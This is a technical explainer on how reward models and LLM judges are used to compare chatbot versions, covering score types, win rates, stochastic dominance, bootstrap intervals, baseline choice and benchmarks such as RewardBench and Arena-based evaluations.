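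While building the chatbot, Meta trained five successive versions with human feedback. Within each round, the team chose among trial models by looking first at scores from the latest reward models, which was cheaper and faster than asking people. People evaluated only the major versions. To check that rising scores reflected better answers, the team also scored answers with a more general reward model it had trained on public preference data, and saw no divergence between the two sets of scores.

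Touvron and colleagues also compared successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts. When Meta's own reward models scored the answers, Llama 2-Chat won more than half the comparisons on both sets from the third version on. Because those reward models might be biased towards the chatbot they had helped to train, the researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. The lead shrank, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the comparisons.

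Human ratings showed a smaller gap between Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT than the reward models' scores did. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, with three raters each, the largest Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, a win rate of about 52% if each tie counts as half a win. The human evaluation used different prompts, with no coding or reasoning tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the reward models' scores seem to have correctly shown that Llama 2-Chat was improving, but overstated how much.

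This evidence dates from 2023 and covers one developer's own models, scored by reward models that the developer kept retraining on new answers from those models. The task became harder even during the project. As the chatbot improved, annotators increasingly marked one answer as only negligibly better than the other. Today's chatbots are much stronger, and a reward model that could track Llama 2-Chat's large early gains might not detect the difference between two trial versions of a current chatbot.

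### Other models, other numbers

Bradley-Terry models with one output are the most common kind of reward model, but several other designs also produce a number for comparing answers.

| Type | What it reads | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Prompt and one answer | The difference between two scores gives the log odds of a preference |
| Regression | Prompt and one answer | A predicted rating, for example from 0 to 4 |
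| Joint comparison | Prompt and both answers | Confidence that one answer beats the other |
| DPO-implied | Prompt and one answer, with two language models | How much preference training raised the answer's probability |
| Reasoning first | Prompt and one or two answers | A grade, a choice or a probability, written after an explanation |

A **regression reward model** learns to predict the rating that people gave to a single answer, usually by minimizing the squared error. If an answer has a rating of 3 and the model predicts 3, the error is zero. Adding 1 to every prediction raises that error to 1, so the scores can't all be shifted by a constant without affecting the fit. The raters' scale therefore sets both the zero and the unit. In HelpSteer2, 0 means not helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful. The drawback is that the scale depends on raters keeping to one standard, which Arena's voters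 did not do.

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same prompts and answers. Annotators first rated both answers from 0 to 4, then said which they preferred and how strongly. The strength of the preference correlated closely with the difference in helpfulness ratings (0.90). But when two answers had the same rating, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, and a regression model cannot learn those preferences from the ratings.

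On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, the regression model scored 93.0%. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5%, and a version that gave more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the choice of method hardly matters as long as training uses all the information in the labels. The 0.3-point gap between the regression model and the weighted version is too small to matter, particularly because they picked each model's best checkpoint by its result on the same benchmark. Training first on ratings and then on preferences reached 93.7%.

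RewardBench compares only answers to the same prompt, so the free constants don't affect its results. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a clearer difference when choosing answers across prompts. They trained small models on HelpSteer2 pairs and used each to select the top 30% of a pool of answers. The regression model's selection had an average rating 0.18 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model's.

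*WildReward* uses ordinal regression, which predicts the probability of each of several ordered levels. The levels describe how satisfied users seemed in real conversations, so training requires no preference pairs.

**Reading both answers together.** *LLM-Blender* (2023) introduced the design behind PairRM, a small model that reads the prompt and both answers as one text. This lets it compare details, such as different dates given for the same event. It returns a score for each answer, and the difference between the scores is its confidence that the first answer is better. Each score applies only to that pair, so a developer cannot reuse it to compare either answer with a third. Comparing a dozen trial versions on one prompt takes 12 scores from an ordinary reward model but 66 comparisons from this kind. The comparisons can also form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A,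 which is impossible when each answer has one fixed score.

**Scores from DPO-trained chatbots.** Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a chatbot on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the resulting chatbot nevertheless contains one. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trained chatbot gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the probability under the reference model, usually the same chatbot before this training. The implied reward is

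r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x),

where β is a setting that controls how far the chatbot may move away from the reference. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over all possible answers, which is hopeless. But Z depends only on the prompt, so it is one of the free constants and cancels in any comparison between two answers to the same prompt. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of how reward models treat African American Language, used this shortcut: the answer with the larger log ratio wins.

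If β is 0.1 and the log ratios of two answers are 14 and 6, the implied rewards differ by 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, which again gives the first answer a 69% probability of winning. The score measures how much preference training raised an answer's probability. An answer that was likely both before and after training gets a score near zero, however good it is. The method also requires exact probabilities from both models, so it is mostly limited to models with public weights.

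**Reasoning before the score.** The remaining design keeps the language model's ability to generate text. Wang and colleagues trained a model to explain the strengths and weaknesses of two answers and then name the better one. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, below the same model trained only to name the better answer (90.0%) and well below models that return a number directly. It also had to generate hundreds of tokens for each comparison, while a scalar reward model needs about as much computation as generating one token. The training data covered only about 6,600 pairs of answers, and the explanations had no fixed format. Wang and colleagues warned that other data might lead to a different conclusion.

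*Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes a way to get a meaningful number from a model of this kind. The model, which may reason first, writes the probability p that answer B is better. Training then applies a penalty of (p − 1)² if the person comparing the answers chose B and p² otherwise. If 70% of people prefer B, the average penalty is 0.21 for writing 0.7 and 0.30 for writing 1. The average penalty is lowest when p equals the true share, so training pushes the model directly towards calibration.

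An LLM judge can also grade answers without any such training. A typical prompt, from *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), asks for a brief justification followed by a score from 1 to 10. There are few possible grades, and only the prompt's wording defines them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 grade every answer ten times with a single digit and no written justification, then averaged the results. Even after averaging, 27% and 36% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. The grades also varied between prompts far more than human ratings did, and in HelpSteer2 differences between prompts accounted for about half of the grades' total variation. Giving the judges a named scale with fixed end points did not make their grades comparable across prompts.

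## How do scores become a comparison between two models?

To compare chatbots X and Y, a developer runs both on the same n prompts and scores all the answers with one discriminator. If aᵢ is X's answer to prompt xᵢ and bᵢ is Y's, the improvement of X over Y on that prompt is

dᵢ = r(xᵢ, aᵢ) − r(xᵢ, bᵢ).

The n improvements form the improvement distribution. Because the prompt constant cancels in each subtraction, a gain on an algebra question can be pooled with a loss on a necklace question. The developer then has to make a decision based on this distribution.

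### What two separate histograms hide

Subtracting Y's score from X's on each prompt shows how the models compare prompt by prompt, which separate plots of their scores do not. Suppose Y scores 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts. If X also scores 1, 2 and 3, the models tie on every prompt and X's win rate is 50%, counting each tie as half a win. If X scores 2, 3 and 1, it beats Y by one point on two prompts and loses by two points on the third, so its win rate is 67%. X's histogram is the same in both cases. The average difference is also the same, because it always equals the difference between the two models' averages.

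Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, published separate score distributions for four versions of OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta: the original, one trained to copy preferred answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), one trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), and one trained with both. A public reward model scored their answers to 50 ordinary prompts and 50 prompts that mentioned killing or rape. Pant counted an answer to an ordinary prompt as helpful if it scored above −2, and an answer to a violent prompt as harmless if it scored at least −3. Pant chose these thresholds by looking at sample answers.

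| Version | Helpful answers | Average score, ordinary prompts | Harmless answers | Average score, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | −2.89 | 42% | −3.60 |
| SFT | 56% | −1.32 | 48% | −3.52 |
| DPO | 46% | −2.35 | 36% | −3.58 |
| SFT and DPO | 66% | −1.15 | 44% | −3.68 |

Pant also drew box plots, in which a box covers the middle half of the scores and a line marks the median. The original model had the lowest medians and the widest spread. The evidence for helpfulness is decent. The original had 11 answers above the threshold and the version with both kinds of training had 33, so at least 22 of the 50 prompts must have gone from an answer below the threshold to one above it. The 44-percentage-point gap is also far larger than its margin of error, which is about 17 points even without pairing answers by prompt.

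The harmlessness results support much less. The original model gave 21 harmless answers, and the version trained with both SFT and DPO gave 22. One answer may have become harmless while the rest stayed the same, or 22 may have become harmless while 21 became harmful. The box plots fit both possibilities, and the difference matters for safety. The ranking of the versions also depends on whether they are compared by average score or by share of harmless answers. DPO alone slightly raised the average but lowered the share, while SFT and DPO together did the opposite. Pant writes in the abstract that the combination is the best on every metric, although SFT alone produced more harmless answers. The widest gap between any two versions is 12 points, well within its margin of error of about 19.

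Applying the thresholds to raw scores creates another problem. Pant reports that the original model often gave empty or irrelevant answers, which received very low scores. An empty answer to a question about murder is harmless, but a low enough score puts it in the harmful group. The scorer was a DeBERTa reward model that *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) classes as weak. A better scorer would help, but Pant could also have learned more from the existing scores. All four versions answered the same prompts, so Pant could have measured improvement by subtracting one version's score from another's on each prompt.

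### Six summaries of the same improvements

Suppose X beats Y by 0.2 points on eight prompts and loses by 3.0 points on two. In the table, σ is the logistic function and s is the standard deviation of the improvements.

| Figure | Formula | Value here | Use it to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean improvement | d̄ = (1/n) Σ dᵢ | −0.44 | whether X gains or loses points overall |
| Median improvement | middle value of the sorted dᵢ | +0.2 | what happens on a typical prompt |
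| Win rate | (number of dᵢ > 0, plus half the number of dᵢ = 0) / n | 80% | how often X's answer scores higher |
| Soft win rate | (1/n) Σ σ(dᵢ) | 0.45 | how often people would choose X's answer, if the scores are calibrated |
| 10% quantile | value with a tenth of the dᵢ at or below it | −3.0 | how much X loses on its worst prompts |
| Standardized effect size | d̄ / s | −0.33 | how large the mean is next to the variation between prompts |

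X wins on 80% of the prompts but has the lower average score. On the eight prompts where X leads by 0.2 points, about 55% of people would choose its answer. On the two where it trails by 3.0 points, only about 5% would. The soft win rate averages these probabilities: (8 × 0.550 + 2 × 0.047) / 10 = 0.45. A random person given a random prompt from the set is therefore slightly more likely to choose Y's answer. The win rate doesn't reflect this because it counts a narrow lead and a large deficit equally.

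The right figure depends on the decision. For casual chat, where a poor answer does little harm, the median or the win rate may be enough. For medical questions, the two heavy losses matter more, and the lower quantile reflects them. Either way, the developer should read the answers to those two prompts. X may have failed badly, Y may have been unusually good, or the discriminator may have scored one of the answers wrongly. Such scoring errors affect the mean most. If the two losses should have been 0.5 points each, the mean would be +0.06 instead of −0.44, while the win rate would still be 80%.

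The standardized effect size is mainly useful for planning a test. Multiplying it by √n gives the distance of the mean from zero in standard errors, so at an effect size of −0.33, roughly 35 prompts of the same kind would put the mean two standard errors below zero. It is a poor measure of quality because s also grows when X does unusually well on a prompt. For example, nine improvements of +0.2 and one of +0.4 give an effect size of 3.5. Raising the +0.4 to +5.0 lowers the effect size to 0.45, even though X's result improves on that prompt and stays the same on the others.

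### When the scale changes

Multiplying every score by the same positive number cannot change the win rate or the sign of the mean, but it can change the soft win rate a lot. If the reward model's scores were three times as large, the soft win rate here would be 0.52 instead of 0.45, putting X ahead, and at ten times the size it would be 0.70. As the scores spread out, σ(dᵢ) approaches 1 for every win and 0 for every loss, so the soft win rate approaches the ordinary one. When the differences are very small, σ(d) is close to ½ + d/4, so the soft win rate is above one half if the mean is positive and below it if the mean is negative. The soft win rate therefore means little until someone has checked the scale of the scores against human choices.

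An uneven change of scale can also reverse which model has the higher mean. Suppose Y scores 1.0 on all ten prompts, while X scores 1.2 on eight and −2.0 on two. A second reward model ranks all these answers in the same order but moves every score below 1.0 to a tenth of its original distance from 1.0. X's two bad answers now score 0.7, so each loses to Y's by 0.3 instead of 3.0, and X's mean improvement over Y rises from −0.44 to +0.10. X's win rate is still 80%, because a transformation that preserves order doesn't change which of two answers scores higher.

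A one-point difference may not mean the same thing in two reward models, so the win rate is safer to compare across them than the mean score. The mean uses more information, but developers should rely on it only if they trust the sizes of the gaps between scores.

### Comparing whole distributions

A developer who doesn't want to choose a single summary figure can check whether one model is better at every point of the distribution, which is called stochastic dominance. Let Q_X(p) be the p-quantile of model X's scores, the value with a share p of the scores at or below it.

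- X dominates Z to the first order if Q_X(p) ≥ Q_Z(p) for every p. X's worst result is at least as good as Z's worst, its median at least as good as Z's median, and so on up to the best.
- X dominates Z to the second order if the average of X's worst results is at least as high as the average of Z's, whether one takes the worst 1%, the worst half or all of them.

Anyone who prefers higher scores should prefer a model that dominates to the first order. Second-order dominance is easier to achieve, and anyone averse to risk should prefer a model that has it. In the ten-prompt case, suppose a third model, Z, scores 0.1 above Y on five prompts and 0.1 below Y on the other five. Neither X's nor Z's improvements over Y dominate to the first order, because X's have the better median but the worse minimum. But Z dominates X to the second order. The worst fifth of Z's improvements averages −0.1, against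 −3.0 for X. The worst half averages −0.1 against −1.08, and the whole set averages 0 against −0.44. A ranking by win rate over Y would put X first, 80% to 50%.

The same thing happened with real models. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) ranked twelve models on 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic metrics into one score per answer. Exact dominance rarely holds in a finite sample, so they measured how close one model comes to dominating another. Their violation ratio is the share of the squared gap between the two models' curves that favours the second model. It runs from 0, when the first model fully dominates, to 1, when the second does. They ranked the models by their average violation ratio against all the others. Flan-T5, a Google model, came close to last in this ranking but sixth by mean win rate, because counting wins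 ignores how bad the losses are.

The dominance rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.70 to 0.75 with a ranking based on ChatGPT's grades, while the win-rate ranking did not match it well. The comparison somewhat favors the dominance rankings, though, because Nitsure and colleagues also used dominance to turn ChatGPT's grades into a ranking.

They also compared each model's scores as a separate distribution, which is risky with a reward model. Suppose X scores 1 and −0.5 on two prompts and Z scores 0 on both. X has the higher average but the lower minimum, so neither has second-order stochastic dominance over the other. Adding 1.5 to both models' scores on the second prompt gives X 1 and 1, and Z 0 and 1.5. X now has second-order dominance, although the reward model's preferences between answers to the same prompt haven't changed. Subtracting a common baseline's score on each prompt removes such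 arbitrary constants, but the result may then depend on the choice of baseline, because this also shifts each prompt's scores by a different amount.

### How certain is the result?

Another set of prompts would have given other improvements. The paired bootstrap estimates how much the result would vary:

1. Draw n prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and keep both models' scores for each prompt together.
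2. Calculate the mean, win rate or other figure from the n improvements.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the ten-prompt case, the interval runs from −1.40 to +0.20 for the mean and from 50% to 100% for the win rate. X has the higher mean in 11% of the resamples, the ones that include neither of its bad prompts. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026), a study of search systems, calls the order of two systems uncertain if the weaker one leads in more than 5% of resamples. By that rule, ten prompts are not enough to say that Y has the higher mean.

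Resampling cannot reveal failures that the test set doesn't contain. If X fails badly on one prompt in a hundred, a set of ten prompts misses the problem about 90% of the time, and the bootstrap then gives a narrow interval that doesn't reflect it.

For a simple average over many prompts, the developer can use the standard error s/√n and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Lower quantiles and violation ratios are complicated enough to justify using it.

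Keeping the scores in pairs makes the estimate more precise, because

Var(d) = Var(r_X) + Var(r_Y) − 2 Cov(r_X, r_Y).

If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, comparing the models on the same prompts halves the variance of the estimated difference, the same reduction as doubling the number of prompts. Reward scores may benefit especially, because any constant they include for all answers to a given prompt adds to the variance of each model's scores but cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's.

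#### Several answers per prompt

A chatbot usually gives a different answer each time, so some of the variation has nothing to do with the choice of prompts. With K answers from each model to every prompt, the developer averages each model's K scores and then subtracts. The variance of the mean improvement becomes

(V_prompts + V_answers / K) / n,

where V_prompts is the variation between prompts in the expected improvement, and V_answers is the variation from sampling the answers. For the win rate, the developer can compare all K × K pairs of answers to each prompt and average the results. The K answers don't count as K new prompts.

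Miller works through a case in which sampling accounts for two thirds of the variance. Two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. He advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because that changes the chatbot being tested and may increase the variation between prompts.

It is less clear how much extra answers help in practice. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that sampling usually contributed more to the noise in paired comparisons than the choice of questions did. On a coding test with 164 problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many answers. But Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers. In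 *CyclicJudge* (2026), where LLM judges graded open-ended answers from five models, sampling new answers contributed a variance of at most 0.27 for any model, while differences between prompts contributed 0.39 to 1.53. Some of that prompt variation would cancel in a paired comparison, so the two results don't strictly conflict. A developer can find out how much extra answers would help with a particular reward model by scoring a few answers to each of about fifty prompts before the main test.

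#### Related prompts

Test sets often contain groups of similar prompts, such as paraphrases, translations or several questions about one document. A model that misreads a document may lose on every question about it, so ten related prompts provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Resampling whole groups corrects for this. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points when he accounted for the passages and 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent.

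*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. This can change a conclusion. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used only 20 items, with 84 generated answers each. For one effect, resampling whole items raised the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect, from 0.025 to 0.18. The effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the resamples, so the higher p-value doesn't mean there was no effect. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides these decades-old techniques for language model tests.

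### What the interval leaves out

All these calculations treat the discriminator's scores as correct. If a reward model overrates each of X's answers by 0.3 points because of their formatting, every improvement is 0.3 points too high, and so is the mean in every resample. Adding prompts then makes the result more misleading in one respect, because the interval narrows around the wrong number.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, showed this with LLM judges. Three judges, each with five wordings of the instructions, graded the answers in 4,676 Arena battles. Messing then calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge with one wording and checked how often they contained the average over all fifteen combinations. The intervals were reasonably reliable with 100 battles, but with 2,000 they contained the average only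 78% of the time. A reward model has no instructions to reword, but another team's reward model, or the same one with other training data, would correspond to another judge. Scoring the answers with several reward models gives some idea of this error, but it cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make. Messing also checked the intervals against the judges' own average, not the human verdict.

If a judge ranks models wrongly, collecting more of its scores may not correct the ranking. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, show that when answers are either right or wrong, a judge that makes mistakes still ranks models correctly given enough data, if its error rates are the same for every model and it favours right answers over wrong ones. With three or more grades, the judge's scores may be compatible with several different true rankings, even with unlimited data.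 Reward models use much finer scales than three grades, so they don't obviously avoid this problem. To tell which ranking is correct, the developer needs outside information, usually human labels for some of the answers.

### From two models to many

The simplest way to compare a dozen trial versions using an ordinary reward model is to give every version the same prompts and rank them by average score. The choice of baseline doesn't affect this ranking, because measuring improvement over a baseline subtracts the baseline's average from every version's average. The baseline can affect a ranking by win rate, as these invented scores for three versions show.

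| Version | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two prompts out of three. Such a cycle can arise here only when wins are counted over several prompts. A Bradley-Terry model with one rating per version rates all three equally and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although one version in each pair actually wins on 67% of prompts. If A is the baseline, C ranks ahead of B, even though B beats C directly.

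#### Choosing a baseline

LLM judges, which have to read each pair of answers together, commonly compare every model with a single baseline. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of baseline matters. They had five LLM judges compare every pair among 22 models on 750 prompts, then checked how well a ranking from a single baseline matched the ranking from all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.957 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest. The weakest models also made poor baselines.

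OpenAI's o3 beat all 21 other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts. From those prompts, a developer can learn that o3 is good, but very little about which of the others is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if their results against the baseline differ. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the best case. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model wins 55% of the informative prompts, a developer needs 617 of them. That requires about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,370 with o3, both more than the 750 in the test set.

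These judges returned one of five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win. Taking the strength of the verdict into account reduced the number of prompts needed from 1,143 to 930 in a typical case. A reward model can measure the margin more finely. If o3 beats one trial version by 1 point and another by 4, both lose, but the first still scores 3 points higher than the second. With an ordinary reward model, the developer can also compare any two versions directly by subtracting their scores, without a baseline. The advice to pick a middling baseline matters for LLM judges, for reward models that read both answers together, and for anyone who reports only win rates. For testing whether a new version improves on the current one, the current version is the natural baseline, however strong it is.

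Intervals relative to a baseline, Y, can also mislead when two trial versions differ a lot from Y but hardly at all from each other. Both versions will have wide intervals against Y, and these may overlap almost completely. Wang points out that the variance of the direct difference between the two versions can be much smaller, so the developer should calculate that difference and its interval.

#### When the models are near-copies

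Bradley-Terry ratings underestimate how often the higher-rated of two closely related models wins. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. They multiplied the difference in ratings in the usual formula by a factor k, so that the log odds of a win are k(ξₘ − ξₘ′), with k = 1 for unrelated models. k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

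A likely explanation is that two unrelated chatbots differ in many ways, some of which are a matter of taste. Near-copies, such as two versions of one model, share most of their habits, so the vote depends on the few details where one is better. In the data, similar wording and formatting predicted more decisive votes. Votes between versions of one model also ended in ties more often (44%) than votes between unrelated models (35%). A smaller and newer set of votes showed the same pattern, though the estimates for each kind of relationship were uncertain.

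Correcting for family relationships barely changes the leaderboard, moving no model by more than 8 points on the Arena scale. It also has a modest effect on the odds, since a multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% into 57% and a predicted 70% into 76%. But a developer choosing between an old version and a new one needs those odds, and can avoid the problem by comparing the two directly. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 direct votes give the win rate to within 3 points, while votes against other models leave an error of about 2.5 points however many there are.

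It is not yet known whether reward models have the same fault. They apply the Bradley-Terry formula to answers to a single prompt, whereas much of the Arena effect could come from combining many prompts into one rating. In older human comparisons of summaries, pairs from the same model gave a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone. If reward models do have this fault, soft win rates between two trial versions will be somewhat too close to 50%.

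#### Picking the best of a dozen

The highest scorer among many versions tends to look better than it is. If twelve versions are equally good and their average scores have independent errors of the same size, the top one will on average appear 1.6 standard errors too good. Messing projects that someone who enters 27 equally good variants on Arena and reports only the best would gain about 10 points with human voting, 41 with a single LLM judge and one wording, and 7 with three judges and five wordings. Nitsure and colleagues guard against chance findings by dividing the significance level by the number of pairs, which for twelve models gives 0.05/66, or about 0.0008, per test.

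A developer can also score the winner and the current version again on new prompts. This removes any advantage the winner got by luck on the first set, but if it won because the discriminator overrates its style, it will probably win again.

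## Does the discriminator pick the answer that people prefer?

Before using a discriminator to compare chatbots, a developer can test it on pairs of answers in which the better one is labeled. The discriminator scores both answers in each pair. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score, compared with 50% for guessing.

The chance level depends on the format. If the discriminator has to find the one good answer among four, guessing gives 25%. LLM judges read both answers together and may favour whichever comes first, so researchers usually run each pair twice, swapping the order. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) averages the two results, which keeps the chance level at 50%. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) instead counts a judge as wrong whenever its two verdicts contradict each other. A judge that guesses at random each time then scores 25%,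 and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. Under that rule, a score of 50% is a better result for an LLM judge than for a reward model.

### Where the labels come from

Users disagree about which answers they prefer, so no discriminator can match all their votes. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) estimate that such disagreement limits accuracy to 60% to 70% on some older collections of human preferences. The estimate is rough, because several reward models in their results averaged about 75% over four such collections.

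Experts can catch errors that ordinary voters miss. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses pairs built from scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses, keeping only those in which a scientist rated one hypothesis above the other. These labels are still opinions, though better informed ones.

For some questions, researchers can check the answers by running the code or comparing a result with the known solution. A perfect discriminator could reach 100% accuracy on these questions. But a discriminator that does well on them may still be poor at predicting which of two correct explanations people will like.

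### RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench, the first widely used test of reward models. Its four main sections cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. For many pairs of answers, the way the researchers made the pair determines which answer is labeled better. For example, they paired working code with the same code containing a bug, and answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from the far weaker Alpaca 7B. In the harder chat section, some of the wrong answers are well written but respond to a slightly different question.

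ArmoRM, the best reward model in the 2024 paper, scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9% on ordinary chat and 76.8% on harder chat. The scores implied by DPO-trained chatbots were less dependable. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 reached 97.5% on ordinary chat but only 52.8% on the older human preference data, barely above chance.

RewardBench is now too easy to show which good discriminators are better. In *SESSE* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has no special training as a judge, chose the correct answer in about 94% of 1,000 RewardBench pairs.

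### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has four answers per prompt, and in five of its six domains only one of them is right. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from real chatbot users, so they are less likely to have been in a reward model's training data. The table compares the paper's leading reward model, the eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as an LLM judge.

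| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does | Source of the labels | Skywork V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models that agree | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 |
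| Safety | 450 | Helps or refuses as appropriate | Written criteria and a manual check | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | Wrong answers made from altered prompts | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several correct answers | Manual check | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Ties domain contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If a reward model scores "red" two points above "green", a chatbot that happens to say "red" will score two points higher than one that says "green", even though both answers are correct.

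Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version, partly because the format now requires them to score the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A reward model that is right on 90% of pairs would do this only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent. They usually aren't, because a right answer that the model underrates tends to lose to several wrong ones at once, so the format alone probably lowers the score by less than 17 points.

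Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts its practical usefulness. They had a chatbot write 16 answers to each prompt in several other tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The quality of the selected answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

The benchmark scores were much less useful for predicting the results of training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train one chatbot by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. The chatbot began with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about 60, as long as they came from the same family of models as the chatbot and had learned from similar prompts. Reward models from another family did much worse,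 including some with top benchmark scores. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to give worse training results, but above a moderate level, a higher score made little difference.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested the link to human votes more directly. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is what reward models are usually used for.) Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on answers from 20 chatbots, and a separate set of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. Each of these prompts has 32 attempts, all from one model, so that the right and wrong attempts have much the same style.

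Frick and colleagues then had nine well-known reward models each select training data for the same chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer that each reward model ranked highest became the preferred answer, and the answer at a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. Training on these pairs with DPO produced nine chatbots that differed only in which reward model had selected their training data. The researchers put all nine on Arena for six days in September 2024, together with three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 blind votes.

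| Reward model | Accuracy on Arena votes | Spearman's ρ for ranking 20 chatbots | Arena rating of the resulting chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
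| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The original chatbot had a rating of 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. On the usual chess scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst new chatbots means the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Accuracy on human votes predicted the new chatbots' ratings best of all the measures Frick and colleagues tried, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on checkable answers predicted them less well. Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ, which measure how well a reward model ranks whole chatbots, barely correlated with the ratings. A reward model's performance on its weakest kinds of prompt was slightly more predictive than its average performance, perhaps because training exploits any weakness. RewardBench scores correlated negatively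 with the ratings.

The pattern comes from only nine reward models, and two of them account for most of it. The correlation is about 0.71 using the overall accuracies in the table, but about 0.28 without the two Athene models. The test also favours votes as a predictor, because the benchmark's votes, most of the training prompts and the final ratings all came from Arena. A reward model that had learned Arena users' tastes would therefore do well throughout. The negative result for RewardBench also calls for caution, because Frick and colleagues picked reward models that already did well on it. Small differences among high scorers may be mostly noise, even if RewardBench can tell a good reward model from a bad one.

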